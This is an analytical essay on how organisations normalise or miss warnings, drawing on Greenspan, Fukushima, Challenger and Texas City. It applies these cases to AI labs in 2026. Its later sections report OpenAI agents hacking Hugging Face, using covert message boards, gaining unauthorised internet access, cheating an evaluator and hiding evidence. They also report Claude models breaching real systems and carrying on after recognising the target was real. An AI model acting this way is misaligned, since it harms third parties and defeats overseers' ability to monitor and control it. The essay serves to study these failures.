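### Speaking and acting in 2026

In 2019, critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. AI companies are still accused of hype, but other critics now take the warnings at face value and ask why the companies are still building the technology, which is a harder question for a chief executive to answer. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told the public their product might replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them. The article quotes Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime,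 there'll be great companies".

Still, speaking has become safer for the leaders themselves. The heads of three rival companies quickly endorsed Dario Amodei's call for pacing. Scharfstein and Stein's model would predict something like this, because herding can spread a warning as well as suppress one. Once a respected person has warned, agreeing with him is safer for a colleague's reputation than standing apart. The rivals may also have agreed because they had all seen the same evidence, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so their speed does not prove that they were copying him. Either way, Amodei was no longer alone, as Rajan had been at Jackson Hole.

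Warning can bring benefits too. It attracts attention and probably helps a lab hire researchers who care about safety, though investors and rival governments may also take it as a sign that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

A lab leader who slows down alone loses much more than someone who raises an alarm. Raising an alarm embarrasses a person only if no disaster comes, but a lab that slows down loses customers either way. Even if slowing down would spare its leader all blame for a disaster, it is worthwhile to him only if that blame would be more than 1/p times as bad as the loss, or ten times at p = 10%. The loss is now billions of dollars instead of some embarrassment. Blame is also a weak incentive in the worst case, since nobody would be left to blame him after human extinction. After a smaller catastrophe, he could point out that his competitors had been building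 the same thing.

A leader who has warned of a danger but not slowed down might hope the warning would protect him afterwards, since he could say he had asked for rules and governments had not provided them. Prince made a similar defence of his lending, but he could also plead ignorance about the mortgage investments that did the most damage. A chief executive who has published essays about the danger could not plead ignorance of it.

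## Ideology and beliefs that suit the believer

Some insiders say what they believe and are wrong, whereas an official who fears for her reputation may know more than she says. Their mistake may be a sincere theory that has worked for years but fails when it matters most, or a motivated belief, which they hold because it suits them. The two can sound identical, but better evidence can correct a sincere theory, while someone who would lose money or peace of mind by accepting the evidence can usually find a reason to doubt it.

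### What Greenspan took back

Alan Greenspan testified to Congress on 23 October 2008, five weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Henry Waxman, who chaired the hearing, read out past statements in which Greenspan had favoured letting markets regulate themselves, and asked whether he had been wrong. Greenspan replied "Partially," according to the transcript, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2008).

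The "flaw" he admitted was his assumption that banks, out of self-interest, would protect their own shareholders better than anyone else could. He expected a bank that might lose its own money to look hard at its borrowers and trading partners, so that the firms would in effect supervise one another. He had seen some support for this, since the loan officers he knew understood their borrowers' risks far better than the Fed's best regulators did. He was shocked that the system had broken down and still did not fully understand why.

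Greenspan conceded that credit default swaps had serious problems, and that firms that turn loans into securities should have to keep a meaningful part of those securities. He defended the other derivatives, mostly contracts on interest rates and currencies, and said they were the only kinds that existed when officials debated derivatives in 1999. That was wrong, because in 1998 the Treasury had already listed credit derivatives among the contracts that Brooksley Born's questions put at risk.

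Greenspan also conceded little about mortgages. He said he had told Edward Gramlich that he doubted new rules would work, and had then expected a subcommittee of the Fed's board to propose some if it thought the problem serious enough. It never did. Gramlich said he had dropped his plan to examine lenders because Greenspan opposed it. Both accounts may be true, in which case Greenspan's views discouraged others from making proposals that might have challenged those views.

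Forty good years are weak evidence about rare disasters, yet they were Greenspan's best defence. He told Congress he had been going for 40 years "with very considerable evidence" that his view worked (PBS, *Greenspan Admits 'Flaw' to Congress, Predicts More Economic Problems*). Suppose one theory is that lightly regulated banking never collapses, and another is that it collapses in 2% of years. If the second is right, there is still a 45% chance of 40 years without a collapse (0.98⁴⁰). Someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely should be only 69% confident in the first after 40 quiet years. Greenspan himself complained that banks' risk models generally used data from just the past two decades, which on the same assumptions would justify 60% confidence.

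Alan Greenspan's belief in free markets was probably sincere. He held it long before he ran the Fed, which paid him the same whether or not the banks grew. But banks and politicians who disliked regulation had good reason to want a chairman who shared that belief, so it may have been influential partly because it suited them.

### The IMF's view of rich countries

The International Monetary Fund did not share the worries that Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, voiced in 2005. In 2011 the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its basic assumptions. The staff were mostly macroeconomists who thought that market discipline would prevent serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They were also "sometimes in awe of" the officials they were supposed to assess, who had better data and large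 teams of well-qualified economists. The evaluators called this intellectual capture, which resembles regulatory capture but works through admiration rather than money.

The evaluators' most telling evidence is that the staff treated missing data differently in rich and poor countries. They raised the alarm about some poorer countries despite lacking information about them, yet praised the financial systems of some rich countries despite lacking information about their banks. Demanding less proof of danger in poorer countries may have been reasonable, since they had suffered most of the recent crises. But the staff's deference to rich countries, though sincere, was also useful to them. Several senior staff members said that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and others felt they could not speak frankly to the governments that owned the Fund.

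In a reply published by the IMF (2011), the staff called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and said that they had probably considered contrarian views but misjudged them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They added that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a fair objection to hiring a more varied staff as the main cure, but it is less convincing as a defence, since the staff had an obvious interest in an explanation that made their mistake look reasonable.

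### How denial spreads

A theory that explains groupthink, rather than just describing it, has to show why sensible people would ignore bad news together. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a group in which everyone sees the same news and nobody learns from watching others. People care about what will happen to them and about how they feel while they wait for it. They can accept bad news and stop work on a failing project, or explain the news away, stay hopeful and carry on.

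What each person does depends on how the others' denial affects him. Suppose a project is sound 90% of the time. If everyone works on it, a sound project brings each member of the team 10 and a flawed one costs each of them 20. Half of that comes from a member's own work and half from his colleagues'. Working takes effort worth 1, and looking forward to a result matters 0.8 times as much as the result itself. Now bad news arrives:

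- If his colleagues accept the news and stop, a member who also accepts it expects 0. Denial would let him look forward to 10, which is worth 8 to him, but working on a flawed project would cost him 11. He accepts the news.
- If his colleagues carry on, a member who accepts the news knows that he will lose 10 whatever he does. If he denies it, he expects to gain 7 on average, because he allows for a 10% chance that they are all fooling themselves. That improvement of 17 is worth 13.6 to him, which is more than 11. He joins in the denial.

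The same people with the same facts can therefore settle into realism or denial. In Bénabou's general result, both outcomes are possible if people care about hope neither too little nor too much and the harm a member suffers from colleagues' denial (10 here) exceeds the chance of a flawed project times the gap between a good and a bad result (0.1 × 30 = 3).

When people's denial of a problem helps others, those others become less likely to deny it themselves. If a bank's staff keep making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, they still bring in some money, so a colleague has less to fear from admitting the recession.

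By this reasoning, denial spreads most easily in ventures that are new, complex and usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. Subordinates tend to adopt the beliefs of their leaders, whose mistakes hurt them most. Bénabou adds that the optimism that helps people start a company can become dangerous once the company is big enough to do serious harm.

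Experiments support the first part of the theory, that people's stakes influence their beliefs. In one that Bénabou cites, Guy Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them to predict it accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether a high or a low price would benefit them. Bénabou counts the mortgage managers' house purchases as further evidence. He also cites research finding that banks' analysts understood fairly well how falling house prices would affect mortgage securities but thought a fall very unlikely. An honest mistake could explain the analysts' view equally well. Greenspan had no stake in those securities, yet he told Congress that he had not forecast a large fall either, because there had never been one. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market.

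### Admati on wilful blindness

Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, thinks convenient beliefs still protect a fragile banking system. In a 2016 paper discussed with ProMarket, she argued that banks borrow far too much and that nearly everyone around them has a reason not to notice. Politicians like to guarantee banks' debts implicitly because the cost does not appear in a budget. Auditors and rating agencies are paid by the companies they judge, and journalists depend on powerful people for stories. Academics can build careers on elegant models, even ones that treat crises as unpreventable. Andrews (2017), in *Anat Admati*, describes comparing financial crises to natural disasters as a kind of "willful blindness". Greenspan had made such a comparison when he called the crash a "once-in-a-century credit tsunami".

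Admati contrasts banking with aviation, where a crash is visible and investigators can usually trace it to something a particular person did. The harm from excessive bank debt is spread thinly over the public, so it is easier to overlook. The contrast is broadly right, although the people who approved the Boeing 737 MAX also overlooked serious problems.

When Admati pressed policymakers and academics on bank debt, she felt she had met "a sort of religion", in which people wanted certain things to be true. But she is a party to the dispute, and if she treats every disagreement as blindness, nothing her opponents say can count against her. Some of the people she met agreed to discuss the problem in private but avoided saying certain things in public. They may have been protecting their reputations rather than deceiving themselves.

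### Fukushima and the belief in safety

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast that belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water rose to about 14 metres above sea level, 4 metres higher than the ground around the reactor buildings, and disabled the emergency generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

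A government assessment in 2002 had warned that large earthquakes could strike off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO used the assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could exceed 15 metres, far above its defences. Executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further but did not order new defences, and the plant was still unprotected when the tsunami came.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that its causes had been foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had cited biased calculations to argue that such a tsunami was improbable. But it had also put off work on defences by arguing that calculations of probability were too uncertain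 to base safety measures on. If TEPCO had been honestly unsure about the method, it would have distrusted the reassuring results too.

Japan's nuclear regulators had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to write new rules. A stricter rule would have implied that the existing plants were not safe enough, and TEPCO feared that such a rule would help people who sued. At one point the regulators told power companies that they did not have to plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this. The regulators also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

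Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a report from a separate inquiry, describes how such a system sustains a "safety myth". The regulator sets the company "homework", and once the company passes, everyone treats the plant as safe. Even strict homework covers only the dangers the regulator thought of. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared four of the inquiries into the accident and found that they mostly agreed on the weak oversight and the absence of a safety culture, although the inquiries distrusted one another.

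The parliamentary commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and "groupism". That explanation is doubtful, because American bankers failed in similar ways without those habits, and Japan's Onagawa plant survived the same tsunami.

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen (about $90 billion) because they had failed to act for more than two years. The judges thought that making important rooms watertight would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), so work started promptly in 2008 could have been finished before the tsunami of March 2011.

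Two rulings in 2025 favored the former executives. In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of criminal negligence (The Japan Times, 2025). According to Newsday, the court held that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough for them to have predicted such a tsunami. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen order for much the same reason, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

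These rulings conflict with the commission's view that the accident was foreseeable, but much of its criticism still holds, because an executive may reasonably doubt a forecast of 15 metres and still pay for watertight doors. The courts had to decide whether the estimate was solid enough to make particular people liable. The commission concluded that a well-run company takes precautions against a danger it cannot rule out, even before scientists have settled the details.

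IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* adds, in its account of the June ruling, that the data had given the executives no sense of urgency. That lack of urgency helps them in court, but a comfortable belief in safety would also produce it.

### Three tests of a convenient belief

Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but they can ask three questions about a belief that suits the person who holds it:

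1. Did the belief come before the stake? If so, the stake did not create it.
2. Does the believer say what would change his mind, and does he keep to it?
3. Has the belief ever led him to a decision that cost him something?

Greenspan does fairly well on the three tests. He held his belief before he took the job, and he admitted its flaw when banks failed to protect themselves, though he had not said beforehand what would persuade him. He told Congress that he voted for virtually every regulation that came before the Fed's board, whatever his own preferences, because he had sworn to uphold the law. TEPCO does badly on all three. It had owned the plant for decades when it dismissed the new estimates, it changed its standard of proof to suit its conclusion, and its belief always gave it a reason to wait.

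A belief can pass these tests and still be false, as Greenspan's was. The first question also doesn't account for people who take the job because they already hold the convenient belief. Suppose many equally well-informed people estimate the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and the true chance is 20%. If only those with estimates below 10% are willing to build the technology, the builders' average estimate will be 5%. Each formed their estimate honestly before having any stake, but as a group they badly underestimate the danger.

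### What Amodei believes about building AI

The heads of the frontier labs accept that AI is dangerous, but they can still take comfort in thinking that their own companies reduce the danger. Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail why he thinks his company does, so his reasons can at least be checked.

Amodei calls his main theory the "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains that this means a company spreading good practice by example, not racing to build safe AI first. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them. It also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

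Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its first safety policy, with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators the same day Amodei made that promise. However, all the labs faced government pressure in 2023 and saw the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, so they might have done these things without Anthropic's example. The account of the recruits also comes from the person whose strategy it supports.

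Labs can also copy bad practices. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals the year after Anthropic's. Recruits can reward only what they can see, and they will notice a published policy but probably not how much computing power a lab gives its safety team. So the race to the top should work best for practices that are visible and demand little of a lab, and much less well for anything that slows it down. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

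The belief that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" is more defensible than it first looks. Amodei compares studying the alignment of that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The belief also wasn't obviously convenient for Anthropic. The six-month pause would have covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best, so Anthropic, which was behind, could have used the time to catch up.

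Still, researchers could have learned something from weak models. Biologists discovered a good deal about genes from bacteria, and in October 2023 Anthropic's own researchers published influential work on the inner workings of a tiny language model. Amodei now says that pacing would give society time for public debate, and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start that debate, train inspectors and settle what antitrust law allows. His argument is also dangerous, because if models are too weak to be worth studying until shortly before they become dangerous, the right moment to slow down may be very short, and companies will be under the most commercial pressure when it arrives. In his favour, Amodei changed his mind when the evidence changed, even though slowing down had by then become far more expensive for him.

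Amodei's most basic belief is that the chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on how people build AI. This is almost certainly true. Testers had removed safeguards from the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, so different choices might have prevented the attack. But Amodei also writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, which is a much stronger claim. If careful work reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, the risk would still be intolerable, even though it depended on how people build AI.

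There is little evidence for the stronger claim. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful developer. The company has also told investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. No lab chooses how its rivals build their models.

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had shares in Anthropic. But he had joined the field in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research, and he recalls that the risks then raised the "haunting question" of whether to work in it at all. He reached an answer that allowed him to stay. He formed this belief before he made his fortune but after he had begun his career in AI, and Bénabou notes that people who have joined a group may come to believe in its prospects partly to justify having joined.

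Most of Amodei's beliefs favor continuing to build, so the exceptions are valuable evidence. Anthropic says it had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market. Acting on that fear was costly, though Anthropic was then a small company with few customers to disappoint. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever doubted that AI can be built safely is weaker evidence, because he makes it in a parenthesis and names no result that would convince him.

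## How warnings fade inside organisations

An organisation can miss a danger even if nobody in it has a convenient belief to protect, because the evidence may be spread among people who never put it together. The British sociologist Barry Turner described this in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after studying 84 official reports on British accidents. He found that disasters usually had an incubation period, often lasting years, during which people overlooked or misunderstood a growing number of events that contradicted their beliefs about the hazard.

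One of his cases was a crash at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a crossing with new automatic barriers, and 11 people died. Trains reached the crossing 24 seconds after the warning lights came on. The transporter was 148 feet long and moving at about two miles an hour, so it needed about 50 seconds just to travel its own length. The railway knew the warning time, and the haulage company knew how long the transporter took. A sign told drivers of exceptional loads to telephone the signalman first, but neither the crew nor their police escort did. The company had complained to British Rail about a near miss at another automatic crossing in 1966, and British Rail had dismissed the complaint.

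Turner thought organisations often dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders do not understand the work. He also noticed that a visible problem can draw attention away from a worse one. His evidence has a weakness, though, because it came from inquiries conducted after the outcomes were known. Similar misunderstandings must have occurred at many crossings without causing a crash.

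### The shuttle's damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan studied a case in which engineers had noticed the warning signs and written them down. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage either ring, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it partly eroded one.

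Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol responded to this and later damage in much the same way each time:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger.
2. They formally recorded that the risk had increased.
3. They tested and analysed the problem.
4. They found grounds for tolerating it, and managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely, so similar damage was less alarming the next time.

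This is what she meant by the normalisation of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, gave an example. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and that any erosion meant something was wrong.

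The damage got worse in 1985. In January, gas got past the first ring in two joints during the coldest launch so far, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol suspected the cold, because cold rubber is slow to spring back into the gap that opens when a joint flexes at ignition. But its engineers thought such weather was a freak event in Florida. In April, gas burned through a first ring in another type of joint and damaged the backup. NASA responded by placing a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for every later flight. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

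### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the joints to be about 29°F (−2°C) when Challenger launched the next morning. Thirty-four people from NASA and Thiokol discussed the forecast by telephone that evening. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained why the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer.

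NASA's managers challenged the evidence. They pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again until they could see that the managers had stopped listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said the managers had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". The managers, including Lund, voted to launch without asking the engineers. When Thiokol announced its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line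 spoke up. Mulloy did not tell the officials who made the final decision about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

The engineers had better evidence than they showed. They had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights below 65°F had come back with damage, but only three of the 20 warmer ones had. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300. The records for this comparison already existed, but nobody on the call had put them together.

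### Gamblers or rule-followers

The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. Others said that NASA's managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct and at first expected something similar, since Mulloy's repeated waivers looked like rule-breaking. But in the archives she found that a waiver was a formal procedure that required reasons and signatures.

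If managers had known they were gambling, we would expect them to have kept the damage out of their reports, but they discussed it in one flight review after another. Thiokol's engineers, including some who objected in January, had also accepted the risk on earlier flights. And a short delay would have harmed NASA far less than losing a shuttle.

NASA's later history also supports Vaughan. For years, NASA accepted that pieces of foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. In 2003, under different managers, a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven crew. It is hard to explain this second accident by the recklessness of a few people in 1986. Vaughan helped write part of the report on the Columbia accident, so the report's agreement with her is not independent evidence.

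Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 better than the night before the launch. That night, Thiokol's engineers had already advised against launching, and Mason's remark about hats makes sense only if he thought the engineering answer and the management answer might differ. Vaughan replies that managers normally settled disputes when the data were unclear. That may explain why none of them felt they were breaking a rule, but it doesn't explain why the burden of proof had changed. Lund testified that his team had ended up trying to prove that the joint would fail, whereas at earlier reviews it had to prove that the shuttle was ready to fly. Thiokol was also negotiating a new booster contract at the time, which could have made its managers more willing to agree to the launch without any of them consciously gambling.

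Punishment may deter someone who knowingly gambles, but it does little for a group that believes it is following the rules. Such a group needs to set a limit before the first damaged ring comes back, with a rule that it must stop when it reaches that limit.

### Texas City and the injury rate

Workers at BP's Texas City refinery described the danger plainly, but the company had a number that seemed to contradict them. In late 2004 consultants surveyed more than 1,000 people at the site, and in January 2005 they reported that they had never seen a workplace where the thought "I could die today" was so real for so many. In March a safety plan for the site listed the risk of a death there within 12 to 18 months.

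On 23 March, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in 2007 that the stack had released flammable vapour at least eight times before, and that operators had overfilled the tower during most of its recent restarts. People at the refinery had come to treat both as normal. Three people had died there in 2004, yet the refinery's injury rate for that year was the lowest in its history.

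Most of the injuries counted in an injury rate come from common accidents, such as falls and cuts. Suppose a refinery has 40 injuries a year from such accidents and a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would hurt 100 people. The explosion risk adds one injury a year to the long-run average. If the chance of an explosion doubles, the expected total rises from 41 to 42, but the number of ordinary injuries varies by about six from year to year by chance, so managers would almost never see the change. If they handed out better gloves and prevented ten cuts, the injury rate would fall even though an explosion had become twice as likely.

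Cutting maintenance can reduce injuries for a while, because fewer people are climbing ladders and opening pipes. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its good injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. BP would have learned more about the risk of explosions from counts of small leaks, failed alarms and overdue inspections, because these have the same causes as explosions and happen often enough to track.

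AI labs could make the same mistake. A lab can measure how often its chatbot gives users forbidden answers and lower that rate every month, yet still learn little about whether agents are escaping from its own tests.

### What OpenAI saw in May

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about two months earlier. In May an internal team noticed one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that engineers understood the wider significance of the May traffic only after an audit in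 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). By the dates in Axios's account, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Early accounts put the number of attackers at one or two rather than 700. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR investigated the breach and found that the attack lasted six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

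This looks a lot like a short version of Turner's incubation period. One team had a piece of the evidence in May, the staff on call had another in June, and nobody connected them until July. Staff may also have normalised the warning signs. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability that required them to find ways around obstacles, so strange network traffic could easily have looked like the test working as intended.

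OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". This qualification is fair because it is unclear how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. It is less convincing for the alert of 27 June, because people at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access by then, and pausing one test would have caused little disruption.

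The training process may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reports that agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that the scoring system sometimes rewarded them for it. Whereas each safe shuttle return made NASA's managers more tolerant of damage, these rewards made the agents themselves better at causing the problem.

The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped their message board, they built another within days. Turner's theory does not account for a hazard that hides evidence, which an eroding rubber ring cannot do. A lab's staff can therefore be honest and attentive and still miss a warning because the system they are watching has hidden the evidence.

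### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs examined, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left them connected because of a misunderstanding. Neither company knew about it, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

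As at Hixon, each organisation seems to have relied on a wrong idea of what the other was doing. The evidence was in Anthropic's files for months, but it was hard to find because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records to share with METR, along with a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This search was far more thorough than any Thiokol or BP could have made, because a lab can record nearly everything its agents do. But it relied on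 one Claude model to detect what another had done wrong, and models from the same company may miss the same problems.

Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models believed the systems they attacked were part of an exercise, and the newest of the three stopped when it realised its target was real. But the oldest carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company. By September Anthropic had judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

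Between those two accounts, the label became a political matter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. Engineers know how to fix a misconfiguration, so calling the incidents one makes them seem less alarming, much as "safety factor of three" did for the rings. Boeing also avoided awkward questions by describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Anthropic, at least, corrected the label within weeks.

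### METR's review of the risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that it had missed a gap in the classifiers that automatically filter misuse for eleven months.

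METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

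BP's injury rate would have looked much the same whether or not the refinery was about to explode. Similarly, if Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring answer whether or not its models were safe, that answer is weak evidence of safety. The limits on what the models can do are better evidence, but they are temporary, and METR thinks the same models may already have crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

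The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

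### How fast the news got out

The labs resemble NASA and BP in how they missed the early signs, but they published what they found much sooner.

| Warning sign | First appeared | Understood | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged shuttle seals | November 1981 | Still in dispute the night before the launch | 1986, after the disaster |
| OpenAI's agents on the network | May 2026 | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
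| Claude, first three incidents | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

OpenAI deserves only some credit for openness, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack and would probably have traced it eventually. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence of openness. It could probably have kept quiet, because the victims it reached had not detected anything, but it went public six days after identifying the incidents.

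Candor was also easier for the labs because nobody had died. In 1985, NASA would have found it much harder to admit that its seals might kill a crew, because it would have had to ground the shuttle. A lab that found a similarly expensive flaw in its best-selling model would face a harder choice than either company did in July.

Still, publishing quickly did some good. Anthropic had not known about any of its four incidents before OpenAI's announcement, and it found the first three within three days. Meta also reported that its models had hacked a real system during testing. British Rail received a similar warning about automatic crossings in 1966 and had 14 months to act on it.

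## Speaking up, staying and leaving

An employee who thinks her company is heading for disaster can complain or quit. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book grew out of his observation that Nigeria's state railway was losing freight to trucks but not improving. Hirschman concluded that competition had helped keep the railway bad. The shippers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks and stopped complaining to the railway, and the government covered its losses.

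People who can easily leave have less reason to complain, but managers take their complaints more seriously because they might go. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to an organisation, leads people to put off leaving and try to change things first. But they have little influence if managers are sure they will never leave. The Challenger engineers, for instance, argued hard against the launch but did not threaten to resign.

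Hirschman also saw that people can't fully exit some organisations. Unlike a shopper who changes brands, a researcher who quits an AI lab still has to live with whatever it builds. She may stay because she fears things would get worse without her.

The hope of influencing later decisions can keep insiders in their posts indefinitely. Albert Hirschman's example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described how they kept quiet about one decision to save their influence for the next, which he called the effectiveness trap. Some became accepted critics, whose colleagues expected their objections but didn't act on them. President Johnson would greet one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman regretted that none of them had resigned in public protest. But he also thought that when a powerful state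 is on a dangerous course, it helps if a few sensible people have been too timid to leave and are still there when the crisis comes.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, roughly as many as the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%) and the companies' auditors (10%) combined. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change sharply.

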